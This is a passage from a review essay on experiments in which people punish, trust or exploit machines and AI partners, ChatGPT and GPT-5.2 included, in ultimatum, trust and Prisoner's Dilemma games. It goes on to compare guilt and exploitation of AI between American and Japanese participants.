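| Neutral third party (Blount) | Yes | Yes, without gaining from it | Held out for $2.08 of $10 |
| Proposer with no alternative (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher) | Yes | No | Rejected 18% of 8–2 splits |
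| Random device (Blount) | No | No | Held out for $1.20 of $10 |
| AI partner (BlueSky Education) | No | Probably | Accepted 10% of the money more often than from a person |
| Unfair machine (Eng and Yam) | No | Probably | Retaliated as often as against a person |

People were lenient when the source clearly had no choice, whether it was human or not. The results conflict for machines that appeared to choose. Intention therefore explains leniency toward dice and random programs well, but it is not enough to predict how people will treat a modern AI system.

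Differences among machines support the same conclusion. In *When your boss is a robot*, Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) found that workers were more spiteful toward robot supervisors that seemed more human. If people were lenient toward robots simply because they are machines, how human the robots seemed should not have made much difference.

People do not have to believe that a machine can be hurt before they will pay to punish it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the wish to punish AI, describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which participants discovered that a computer program had given them an unfair share of a common fund. They were willing to give up some of their own reward if the computer also got less. Later, they acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. Evidently they had not acted on that knowledge when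 they decided, or had not thought it mattered.

### Blame and the satisfaction of punishing

Mind perception is the everyday judgment of what kind of mental life something has. Psychologists who study it distinguish agency, the ability to think, plan and act intentionally, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure and fear. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people to compare a range of characters. Respondents rated a robot as having moderate agency and almost no experience, and a baby as the reverse.

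In an ultimatum game, agency matters when the offer arrives, because only a proposer with agency can treat the responder badly on purpose. Experience matters after the responder rejects the offer, because only a proposer that can feel will mind losing the money. A random device has neither, so the responder has no reason to blame it and cannot hurt it. If people see an AI as having some agency and little experience, we would expect them to blame and punish it, but to find this less satisfying than punishing a person.

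Eng and Yam tested this prediction by measuring justice satisfaction, the feeling after a punishment that justice has been done. In their first main study, people felt less of this satisfaction after punishing a machine than after punishing a person. The second and third studies replicated only some of the findings. Eng and Yam therefore concluded only that punishing a machine does not consistently restore a sense of justice the way punishing a person does. The evidence for a difference in satisfaction is weaker than the evidence that people punish the two equally often.

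Their fourth study tested two reasons why punishing a machine might be less satisfying. One is retribution. If people punish to make the offender suffer, punishing one that cannot suffer will disappoint them. The other is communication. If people punish to tell the offender that it did wrong, they will want some sign that it understood.

Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice was done when the machine responded to its punishment, for example by sounding hurt or promising to make fairer offers. These responses closely match the two reasons, since a machine that sounds hurt seems to suffer and one that promises fairer offers seems to have understood. A person who loses $8 need not do either, because the responder can assume that he minds and knows why it happened. The result suggests that punishing a machine feels incomplete partly because most machines do not react.

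It is less clear why people punish machines so readily if it satisfies them less. They may not foresee the disappointment. This fits Ferdig and Mishra's participants, who only afterward reflected that the computer did not care about money. Or people may punish for reasons that do not depend on how they will feel later, such as bringing the other player down to their own level, discouraging bad offers or objecting to them.

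Some evidence favors the second explanation. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,559 people and found that they wanted to punish automated agents despite attributing no mental state to them. According to Ungless and colleagues, the participants thought punishment was unlikely to work as retribution or as a deterrent, and saw it only as a way to reform the machine. But they paid nothing to say they wanted to punish, so their answers may not predict whether people would spend their own money to do it.

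Seeming to have feelings can also protect a machine from punishment, since most people dislike hurting something that can feel. In three studies, researchers presented people with a robot that admitted wrongdoing, and varied whether it was emotional. In the two online video studies, people seemed to punish the robot because they thought it lacked emotions, and its perceived agency mattered less. In the third, a laboratory study, participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. People may therefore find a machine that seems unable to feel both easier and less satisfying to punish, and these two effects could partly cancel out in how often they punish it.

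Signs of distress do not necessarily change how people treat a machine. Hsieh and Cross (2022), in *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots*, had participants play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an expressionless robot to measure how much they normally cooperated. When participants then encountered negative emotional displays, their willingness to cooperate did not change. The study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data, and selective reporting is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

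The two findings are compatible. A machine that sounds hurt may make people feel better about a punishment they have already given without making them more or less likely to give one. An experimenter who measured only rejection rates would miss this effect.

### Anger, and refusing to take part

People might reject an unfair offer to punish the proposer, or because they do not want to be party to it. The impunity game tests for the second motive. It is identical to the ultimatum game except that the proposer keeps his share even if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gets nothing, while the proposer still gets $8.

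Inequity aversion implies that nobody should refuse the $2. Accepting it gives the responder a utility of 2 − 6 × alpha, as in the ultimatum game, but refusing it now leaves her $8 behind, for a utility of −8 × alpha. Accepting is better by 2 + 2 × alpha, so the more she dislikes being behind, the more reason she has to accept. The wish to punish gives her no reason to refuse either, because the proposer keeps the $8 either way.

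Yet in *The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment* (2009), Yamagishi and colleagues found that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version of the impunity game, in which the proposer would never learn of the rejection, so responders could not have been trying to send a message. They argued that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the consequences, and that this disposition benefits them over time because it makes them reliably unwilling to put up with bad treatment.

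In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) repeated the game with 15 students in a brain scanner. Each student received ten offers to split 1,000 yen (about $10), in the same proportions Sanfey used. The students rejected about 45 percent of the unfair offers.

Participants who rejected unfair offers more often showed more activity in the right anterior insula, the region Sanfey had associated with anger at human proposers. The correlation was 0.62, but with 15 people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.86. Takagishi and colleagues concluded that insula activity reflects an emotional reaction to unfair treatment rather than a calculation about restoring equality, because rejection in this game makes the outcome more unequal. They did not have the same people play an ultimatum game, so they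 could compare the two games only across laboratories.

Other experiments have found hardly any rejections in the impunity game, including one by Bolton and Zwick in 1995. Their proposers knew which game they were playing, and responders who came to expect unfair offers may have stopped objecting to them. A later team avoided this problem by telling only the responders which game they were playing, so proposers chose between an equal split and an 80–20 split without knowing whether a rejection would cost them anything. Responders rejected 33 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

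The responders in this experiment also reported being angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they rejected almost none. This is strong evidence that anger alone does not cause rejections. Activity in the muscle used for frowning did not predict who would reject offers either. People seem to have wanted their refusal to achieve something.

The experiments' results vary too much to say how common pure refusal is. One difference is that the later team's responders switched between the two games, which would have made it obvious that refusing was pointless in one of them, while Takagishi and colleagues' students played only the impunity game. Those students and many of Yamagishi and colleagues' participants also received scripted offers, and someone who suspected that no proposer existed might have refused for other reasons.

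People can also reject unfair offers without being angry. In *Are Irrational Reactions to Unfairness Truly Emotionally-Driven?* (2010), Civai and colleagues had participants respond to some offers for themselves and to others on behalf of a third party. Participants rejected unfair offers in both cases, but their skin conductance rose only when they rejected offers made to themselves. People who calmly reject an offer for a stranger seem to be applying a standard for what split is acceptable.

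These results help explain why people still reject some computer-generated offers that nobody chose. If people reject an offer simply because it falls short of a standard, they can apply that standard to a computer's offer as easily as to a person's. Anger at the proposer would then add rejections when someone appears responsible. On this view, the difference in rejection rates between human and computer offers measures only the part of rejection that depends on blame.

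This gap may also have arisen because rejecting the computer's offers could not hurt anyone, rather than because the offers were unintended. A responder who rejects a computer's offer is in much the same position as one in the impunity game, where a refusal does not hurt the proposer. The rejection rates in *Money talks*, 60 percent for people and 34 percent for the computer, are close to those Yamagishi and colleagues found in the ultimatum game and the impunity game, respectively.

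The resemblance could be a coincidence, because another team found a rate of only 6.5 percent in the impunity game. Blount's results also show that intention matters even when a rejection costs someone money. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to let a machine make an unfair offer and give the machine's share to a real person. Rejecting the offer would then cost that person money, even though no human had made it.

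## Taking advantage of cooperative machines

Rejecting an unfair offer costs the responder money, and in some experiments people do it less often when the offer came from a computer. Repaying a generous partner also costs money, and here people's treatment of humans and machines can differ much more. In the trust game that Karpus and colleagues ran in 2019, participants repaid a human partner 75 percent of the time and an AI partner 34 percent of the time.

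People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish and want to protect themselves, or because they expect machines to cooperate and see a chance to profit. Making machines more reliably cooperative should lead people to cooperate with them more if the problem is mistrust, but the more cooperative machines will lose more if people are exploiting them.

### Mistrust or exploitation

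Karpus and colleagues tested both explanations. Mistrust seemed plausible because earlier research had found that people distrust forecasting algorithms even after seeing them make better predictions than their own. The other explanation, which the researchers call algorithm exploitation, is that people expect as much cooperation from an AI as from a human but are more willing to act selfishly toward a cooperative AI than toward a cooperative human.

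Both hypotheses imply less cooperation with an AI than with a human in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so only the other games can distinguish between them. The next table shows what each hypothesis implies for cooperation with the AI, relative to a human, and how often participants cooperated.

| Choice | If people mistrust the AI | If people exploit the AI | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
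|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | Less | Same | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | Same | Less | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Less | Less | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | More | Less | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | Less | Same | 86% | 80% |

In the trust game, a first player who expects repayment earns more by cooperating, so they have no opportunity to exploit the other player. The second player faces no risk of being exploited.

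In Chicken, a player who thinks their partner will cooperate with probability p expects 20 + 50p points from cooperating and 100p from defecting. A purely selfish player should defect only if p is above 0.4. If people had mistrusted the AI, they would have cooperated with it more than with a human in this game, but they cooperated less.

The exploitation hypothesis fits all five rows. The mistrust hypothesis clearly fits only the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the small drop in the Stag Hunt is also in the direction it predicts.

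### The Trust game

In this experiment, 403 people each played once. Among second players who had the chance to repay their partner, 55 of the 73 paired with a human did so (75 percent), compared with 26 of the 77 paired with the AI (34 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference is about 27 to 56 percentage points, so even the low end is a large difference.

Before choosing, 79 percent of second players predicted that a human partner would cooperate, and 83 percent predicted that the AI would. Among first players, 56 percent expected a human to repay them, and 55 percent expected the AI to.

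At these rates, the AI did worse by trusting people than by stopping. Stopping would have left it with 30 points, but letting a human decide earned it only about 24 on average, compared with about 53 for a human first player. Karpus and colleagues point out that machines that learn from dealing with people could come to predict less cooperation and offer less themselves.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

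In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, participants could not be certain that their partner would cooperate. The gaps were much smaller than in the trust game, at 13 points each. Expectations again differed little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 59 percent expected a human to cooperate and 52 percent expected the AI to. In Chicken, the figures were 67 and 70 percent. Participants were also about equally confident in their predictions about humans and the AI.

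Almost the entire gap between cooperation with humans and with the AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma came from people who expected their partner to cooperate. Among them, 71 percent cooperated with a human and 54 percent with the AI. Among people who expected defection, Karpus and colleagues' counts imply rates of 17 and 16 percent. If participants had been as optimistic about the AI as about humans, cooperation with the AI would have risen only from 36 to about 38 percent. The pattern in Chicken was similar, and among people who expected cooperation, 73 percent cooperated with a human and 57 percent with the AI.

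These two results are less secure than the one from the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which only look for a difference in the predicted direction. Their p-values of 0.028 and 0.025 would be slightly above 0.05 in the more common two-tailed test. They registered their plans in advance only for the later experiments. But together, the two gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. They average 13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 23.

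Identifying exploitation from what people say they expected is also risky. Karpus and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate predictions, because payment can tempt people to hedge by predicting the outcome that would hurt them. But someone who defects against a human may justify it by saying he expected the human to defect, and may feel no need for this excuse with an AI. Some people who exploited humans would then not be counted among those who expected cooperation, making participants look kinder to humans than they were.

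Half the participants in these games predicted their partner's choice before making their own, and half chose first. The order made no difference to whether they cooperated. This is some evidence that the predictions were not just excuses for failing to cooperate, but people can form an excuse before they act too. The trust game avoids this problem because the second players knew that their partner had cooperated.

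### Do people just want to beat the machine?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, defecting against a cooperative partner earns the defector more money and also puts them ahead of their partner. People may have defected against the AI because they enjoyed beating it, rather than for the extra money.

In the Stag Hunt, these motives lead to different choices, because a person who defects against a cooperative partner gives up 50 points to finish 50 points ahead.

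Overall, 86 percent of the 105 people who played with a human cooperated, compared with 80 percent of the 100 who played with the AI (one-tailed p = 0.139). Very few people defected when they expected their partner to cooperate, only 2 of 82 against a human and 7 of 79 against the AI. This small difference was significant in a one-tailed test, but Karpus and colleagues attribute it to participants being less confident that the AI would cooperate. Someone who is unsure of their partner has a good reason to take the safe 50 points.

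Even if all seven people were trying to beat the AI, they made up only 9 percent of those who expected it to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 46 percent of the people with that expectation defected, so a strong wish to win cannot explain most of the exploitation.

A mild wish to win could still contribute to defection. Defecting in the Stag Hunt makes sense only for someone who values each point of lead over the other player at least as much as a point of earnings. Someone who valued a lead half as much would cooperate there, but the prospect of a 100-point lead could still make her more likely to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting also earns her more points. Karpus and colleagues claim only that rivalry is not the main reason, and their evidence supports that.

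People can cooperate with an AI and a human at the same rate and still see them differently. Karpus and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices in their own words and had two raters code the answers. People who cooperated with the AI were more likely to cite their own interests, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to cite both players' interests.

### The replications

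In 2020, Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game with 422 people and Chicken with 214, but changed how they described the AI. They told half the participants that the AI's earnings would go to an institution it represented. For the other half, they left out the earlier statement that the AI's developers wanted it to be sensitive to outcomes much as people are.

Under both descriptions, participants still expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, and still exploited it. The original result therefore did not depend on describing the AI as somewhat humanlike.

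The Chicken result held up less well, because more people cooperated with the AI than in 2019. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to people being more cautious and more willing to cooperate in general, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Caution favors cooperation in Chicken because only a defector can end up with nothing.

The pandemic explanation is plausible, but these experiments could not test it. All 636 participants played with an AI, so the human results used for comparison came from before the pandemic. If people had become more cooperative with everyone, a new group playing with humans would also have cooperated more, and the gap might have been as large as before. If only cooperation with the AI had risen, the gap would have shrunk. The participants may also have differed in other ways, since 51 percent of those who started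 these experiments failed the comprehension test, up from 32 percent in the first four.

### Repaying an act of kindness

The trust game is an imperfect test of gratitude because a first player who lets the second player decide may just be hoping to earn 70 points instead of 30. People may assume that an AI is only trying to earn more points, while a human is also being friendly. In that case, they would repay the AI less because its move seemed less kind, not because they were more willing to exploit a machine's kindness.

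Karpus and colleagues designed a game called Reciprocity to deal with this. It has up to three decisions, and players earn stars worth 50 cents each.

1. Player one can end the game or continue.
2. Player two can then end the game or continue. If she continues, she can at best finish with the number of stars she could have secured by stopping, and she may finish with none. Continuing therefore benefits player one and exposes player two to a risk, with no possible gain for her.
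3. Player one then either splits the stars equally, so that each gets two, or takes four and leaves player two with nothing.

When player one takes all four stars, he knows that player two took a risk for him. In the AI condition, the human participants were always player one.

At the first decision, 86 percent of participants continued with a human partner and 91 percent with the AI. Karpus and colleagues take this to show that people expected kindness from both. However, continuing is also the right move for someone who plans to take all four stars, so the 91 percent probably includes some people who intended to exploit the AI from the start.

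At the second decision, 55 percent of human partners continued. At the third, 21 of the 49 participants with a human partner split the stars (43 percent), compared with 11 of the 51 with an AI partner (22 percent). The groups were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 39 percentage points. The result is still useful because Karpus and colleagues registered their plan in advance and the game leaves little doubt about what the partner had risked. In this game and the trust game, people repaid the AI about half as often as a human.

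After each game, participants rated how happy, relieved, victorious, angry, guilty and disappointed they felt on a scale from 0 to 6. The clearest difference was that, among people who had taken all four stars, those who had exploited a human felt significantly guiltier than those who had exploited the AI (p = 0.0003).

Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen person who had exploited a human would report more guilt than a randomly chosen person who had exploited the AI roughly 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

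This comparison may understate how much less guilt people feel toward machines. The people most prone to guilt probably split the stars with a human, so they were not among those who exploited one. Those who did exploit a human still felt guiltier than those who exploited the AI. But participants gave their ratings after the game, so the ratings do not show that expecting to feel guilty stopped anyone from exploiting their partner.

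### Why cooperation from a machine earns less in return

Karpus and colleagues reject the explanation that people cooperate less with an AI because they see it as an outsider. People often cooperate less with outsiders than with members of their own group, which earlier research attributes to expecting less cooperation from outsiders. Participants in the study by Karpus and colleagues, however, expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a human.

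Karpus and colleagues found no support for the idea that people respond to humans by intuition and to machines by deliberation. Inequity aversion could explain the results if people do not mind getting more than a machine, but the researchers doubt that it fully explains cooperation even between humans.

The explanation they find promising is that people may not see an AI's cooperation as a sacrifice. When two people cooperate, each gives up the chance to gain at the other's expense, and each can see that the other has done so. An AI may seem to be only pursuing the objective its developers set for it. On this view, people can be certain an AI will cooperate and still feel they owe it nothing.

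This explanation is close to Rabin's example of a player who earns no gratitude for cooperating because they had no choice. If it is right, people should repay an AI more when they believe it set aside a competing objective. Karpus and colleagues did not vary this belief, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Repeated games in Spain

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2021), in *The “Human Factor” in Prisoner’s Dilemma Cooperation*, compared humans and an AI over several rounds. They trained the AI to mimic human decisions, using earlier sessions in which people played with each other. They also paid participants for accurate predictions, using a method that gave them no reason to misreport their beliefs.

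At the start of each task, participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but they cooperated much less with it from the beginning. In the repeated games, cooperation ranged from 60 to 80 percent with humans and from 20 to 40 percent with the AI. Participants also gave less emotional reasons for their choices when they played with the AI, and the researchers concluded that people lacked empathy with the machine rather than feared it.

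This supports the exploitation hypothesis without relying on unpaid predictions. The gap is about three times as large as in Karpus and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, but repeated play can widen a gap. An AI that copies human play tends to stop cooperating once its partner defects, which gives the partner even less reason to cooperate. Behavior in later rounds therefore reflects how the AI responded as well as how people felt about it.

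The same team later reported a different pattern in *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), which used an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with this agent as with a human in one-shot games, but less likely to in repeated games. Combining people's choices with their predictions showed that, when they expected cooperation, they defected more often against the agent than against a human.

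The one-shot result may not contradict Karpus and colleagues' finding, since one experiment could easily miss a gap of that size. Researchers would need about 225 people playing with each kind of partner to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 49 to 36 percent. The agent's role may also have mattered, since people who exploited it were taking money from a human.

It is harder to explain why a gap appeared only in repeated games. After a few good rounds, players may feel some loyalty to a human partner but not to an agent. They may also have tried defecting to see how the agent would react. Either explanation would leave cooperation in one-shot games unchanged, but neither is established.

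### Language models

Most of these machines could not talk, and participants were unlikely to have used any of them before. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, the large five-game project in which proposers offered less when a language model decided for the responder. Their 2,905 main participants played one-shot games in which ChatGPT sometimes made a decision on behalf of another participant, who received the resulting money. In four of the six treatments, participants made two choices, one to apply if the other player decided personally and one to apply if ChatGPT decided.

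In these treatments, 56 percent of people cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when a human made the other party's decision, and 49 percent did when ChatGPT made it. More than 1,900 people each chose in both situations, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tendency to cooperate less with machines therefore extends to at least one language model.

However, the reasons seem to be different. Among first players, 74 percent trusted a human partner and 62 percent trusted ChatGPT, while cooperation in the Stag Hunt fell from 76 percent with a human to 70 percent with ChatGPT. People who only wanted to exploit ChatGPT would have had no reason to change either choice. Participants also rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, so many of them seem to have mistrusted it.

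There were also signs of exploitation. Second players in the trust game sent back about 8 percent less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, although they had no reason to fear being cheated at that point. They also reported caring less about equality when an AI decided for the other person. Karpus and colleagues found nearly the reverse balance in their trust game, where first players trusted the AI as much as a human and second players repaid it less than half as often.

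Three differences could account for this. ChatGPT's decisions affected a participant's pay, which may have made people reluctant to exploit it. People also compared a human and ChatGPT directly, which gave anyone with a slight doubt about AI a clear chance to act on it. Finally, they knew which system they were facing. But prior experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses from interacting with it, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem.

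*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested these expectations directly. In April 2024, 72 students played a game in which three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects everyone to reason this through fully should pick zero. The students played once against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

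The students picked an average of 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share picking zero rose from 4 percent against people to 15 percent against the models. Of the 11 students who picked zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number so that everyone would share the prize. Both models had picked 50.

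The experiment does not replicate the exploitation result, because players in this game have no way to take advantage of a cooperative partner. All the students also played against people first, so practice may explain some of the drop. At most, the experiment shows that a few people expected language models to be cooperative even in a contest, a belief people need in order to exploit them.

Two experiments in which people and machines could communicate give more direct evidence, but they support different conclusions. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people faced language-model agents with a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. The "machine penalty" is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans did, even though they sometimes broke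 their promises to cooperate. If people simply mistrusted machines, the cooperative agents should have done at least as well as the fair ones. Their failure makes more sense if people saw them as easy to exploit.

By contrast, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports that about 60 to 80 percent of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner, whether human or AI, proposed it and kept its word. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, likewise found that people cooperated at high rates, especially when they could communicate or had just played with a human.

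In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2 or another human. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. Participants playing with GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they could not chat with it and in 84 percent when they could chat once before playing. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another human, although this difference was marginally significant and faded in later games.

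A selfish player had good reason to cooperate in this game, so the result is weaker evidence against exploitation than it looks. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round. Defecting against a cooperative partner earned 37, and mutual defection earned each player 17. GPT-5.2 played close to tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's previous move. Over an expected five rounds against a tit-for-tat player, always cooperating would earn 150 points and always defecting would earn 105.

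People may have cooperated with such a partner because they understood that it would retaliate, so high cooperation does not show that they were unwilling to exploit it. When cooperation broke down, the human almost always defected first. There was also no group in which two humans played without chat, so the 49 percent figure cannot show whether people cooperated less with a silent machine than they would have with a silent human.

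### When exploitation pays

In these experiments, people exploited machines most when they were sure to profit. The gap between how they treated machines and humans was largest in the trust game, where the second player knew that the AI had cooperated and could not respond. The gap was smaller when participants had to guess the AI's move, and it disappeared in at least one repeated game with a partner that talked and retaliated.

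The Spanish results do not entirely fit this, because one of those experiments found a gap only in repeated games. The participants also differed. Karpus and colleagues recruited online workers in the United States, and *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people exploit machines more than humans in some countries but not in others.

A useful next experiment would repeat the trust game with a current language model, use separate groups for human and AI partners, and have nobody else receive the model's money. If second players still repaid the model about half as often as a human, the 2019 result would not depend on the kind of program. If they repaid it almost as often, this might be because people now think of AI systems differently. Dvorak and colleagues' experiment cannot answer this question because it changed the type of machine, the beneficiary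 and the form of comparison all at once.

### Is it wrong to exploit a program?

Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting a machine that cannot feel may often be rational. In their original trust game, a second player who repaid the AI gave up 30 points, or 60 cents. That was more than the 50 cents participants received for taking part, and the instructions didn't suggest that anyone else would get the money. From this point of view, the behavior of the 34 percent who repaid the AI is what needs explaining. They may have assumed that its points mattered to someone, or returned the favor out of habit without considering who would benefit.

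Defecting might still be wrong in two ways. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship*, an essay about care robots, distinguishes wronging a machine from having a bad attitude toward it. Only a machine with interests of its own could be wronged. The program in the 2019 experiments reproduced the frequencies of earlier human choices, and it is hard to see how it could have had an interest in 70 points.

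The objection about attitude applies whatever the machine is like. Someone who takes advantage of every cooperative partner may have a bad character even if some of those partners cannot be harmed. But most of the people who exploited the AI do not seem to be like this. Karpus and colleagues assigned partners at random, and about a quarter of second players took everything from a human while two-thirds took everything from the AI, so roughly 40 percent of people would have exploited the AI but repaid a human. These people were selfish only when they had reason to think that nobody would be hurt, which is a sensible distinction.

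The distinction no longer holds when the way someone treats a machine also affects people. Karpus and colleagues open with the example of a driver in traffic who must decide whether to let in a self-driving car with no passengers. Refusing does not upset the car, but it may delay someone waiting for it or people in the cars behind it. A driver who treats the car as he would treat the program in the trust game is mistaken about who his refusal harms.

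Some participants seem to have made this mistake, or to have cared less about a person's loss when it came through a machine. Dvorak and colleagues' second players sent back less even though another participant received the money, and the Spanish team found that people were more likely to exploit an agent playing for a human. Both groups had less excuse than the second players in the 2019 study, who could reasonably believe they were taking money from nobody.

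## Guilt, shame and differences between countries

Roughly 40 percent of the second players in Karpus and colleagues' 2019 trust game would have taken everything from an AI but repaid a person. They may have expected to feel guilty about cheating a person but not a program. Americans who had exploited the AI did report less guilt, but they rated it after choosing, so the ratings don't directly measure the guilt they expected. Another way to test the explanation is to compare Americans with people in Japan, who treated the two partners more alike.

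### How guilt can replace retaliation

The second player in a one-shot trust game moves last and never meets the first player again, so nobody can punish her for taking all 100 points. Repaying costs her 60 cents. She repays if she expects to feel guilty about leaving the first player with nothing and would pay more than 60 cents to avoid that guilt. Anticipated guilt then motivates her to repay, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game. She may never feel guilty, because she avoids the guilt by repaying.

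How guilty a player expects to feel should depend on what she thinks the other player was hoping for. In *Facing expectations*, people playing a version of the dictator game could adjust their gift to what the recipient expected. A significant share were willing to meet the expectation, provided it expressed a reasonable hope. People seem to dislike disappointing others when the hope is reasonable.

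If machines arouse no guilt, people who repay only to avoid guilt will not repay a machine, even if they expect as much cooperation from it as from a person. The American results fit this pattern, and De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had already proposed the explanation in *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. De Melo and Gratch (2015), in *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, distinguished guilt from envy. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, envy corresponds to alpha, the dislike of being behind, and guilt to beta, the dislike of being ahead. Someone who feels envy but no guilt toward a machine would reject its low offers and also take everything from it when it cooperated.

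The explanation also implies that people who feel as guilty about cheating a machine as about cheating a person will treat the two alike. This is hard to test with American participants alone.

### The same games in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier. They translated the instructions and paid similar amounts in yen. Each person played once, with either a human or an AI that cooperated as often as people in that country had cooperated with each other.

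The next table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Choice | US, with a human | US, with the AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though possibly less than Americans. They found no sign of this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, Japanese second players repaid the AI 10 percentage points less often than they repaid humans, compared with a gap of 41 points in the United States. About two-thirds of the difference between those gaps arose because Japanese participants repaid the AI more often than Americans did, and the rest because they repaid humans less often.

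The 10-point gap in Japan was not statistically significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 26 points less cooperation with the AI to 6 points more. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues calculated that, with the two games combined, they had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. In their abstract, they describe exploitation as absent in Japan, but these numbers don't support a claim that strong, and Japanese participants may well exploit machines a little.

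The evidence that the two countries differ is better. To compare how people treat the two partners, we can divide the odds that they repay the AI by the odds that they repay a human, so that 1 means equal treatment. For second players, this ratio was 0.17 in the United States and 0.65 in Japan, or about 3.9 times as large in Japan (confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among people who expected their partner to cooperate, the Japanese ratio was only 1.8 times as large, and the confidence interval of 0.5 to 5.9 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The evidence for a difference between the countries therefore comes mainly from the second players in one game.

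Expectations do not explain the difference between the countries. Across both games, 57 percent of Japanese participants expected the AI to cooperate and 61 percent expected a human to. Among the Japanese second players in the trust game, the figures were 70 percent for the AI and 82 percent for a human. These players still treated the AI almost as well as a human, while the Americans treated it far worse than a human despite expecting just as much of it.

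### Feelings after exploiting a partner

Participants in Japan rated the same six emotions as the Americans had, on a scale from 0 to 6. The next table gives the average ratings from people who had defected against a cooperative AI in either game.

| Emotion after exploiting the AI | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Angry | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Disappointed | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Happy | 5.1 | 5.7 |
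| Victorious | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Relieved | 4.5 | 5.1 |

All six differences were statistically significant, and the difference in guilt was the largest. A randomly chosen Japanese participant from this group would report more guilt than a randomly chosen American about 79 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Still, people in both countries were mostly pleased with the money.

Americans who had exploited a human reported an average guilt of 1.5, about twice as much as those who had exploited the AI (p = 0.038). People in Japan reported similar levels of all six emotions whichever partner they had exploited. This fits the guilt explanation, since people in Japan also treated humans and the AI more equally than Americans did.

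The statistical support is modest, though. The test of whether the human–AI difference in guilt varied by country gave p = 0.031, which rose to 0.072 when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with economics. A general reluctance among Japanese participants to choose extreme ratings is an unlikely explanation for the result, because Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found that, among people who had cooperated with a cooperative partner, Japanese participants were just as ready as Americans to report extreme emotions.

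LMU's press release, *Philosophy* (2025), is less cautious than the researchers' article. It reports that the researchers think the difference stems from guilt, while the article describes the link between guilt and exploitation as a correlation. The release also extends the finding to people in Europe, although every participant in the comparison was in Japan or the United States.

### Does guilt come before the choice?

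Someone who has just taken all 100 points may feel guilty even if she hadn't expected to. Her guilt rating would then be a result of the decision, so we couldn't use it to explain why she made it. She might also play down her guilt to justify what she did.

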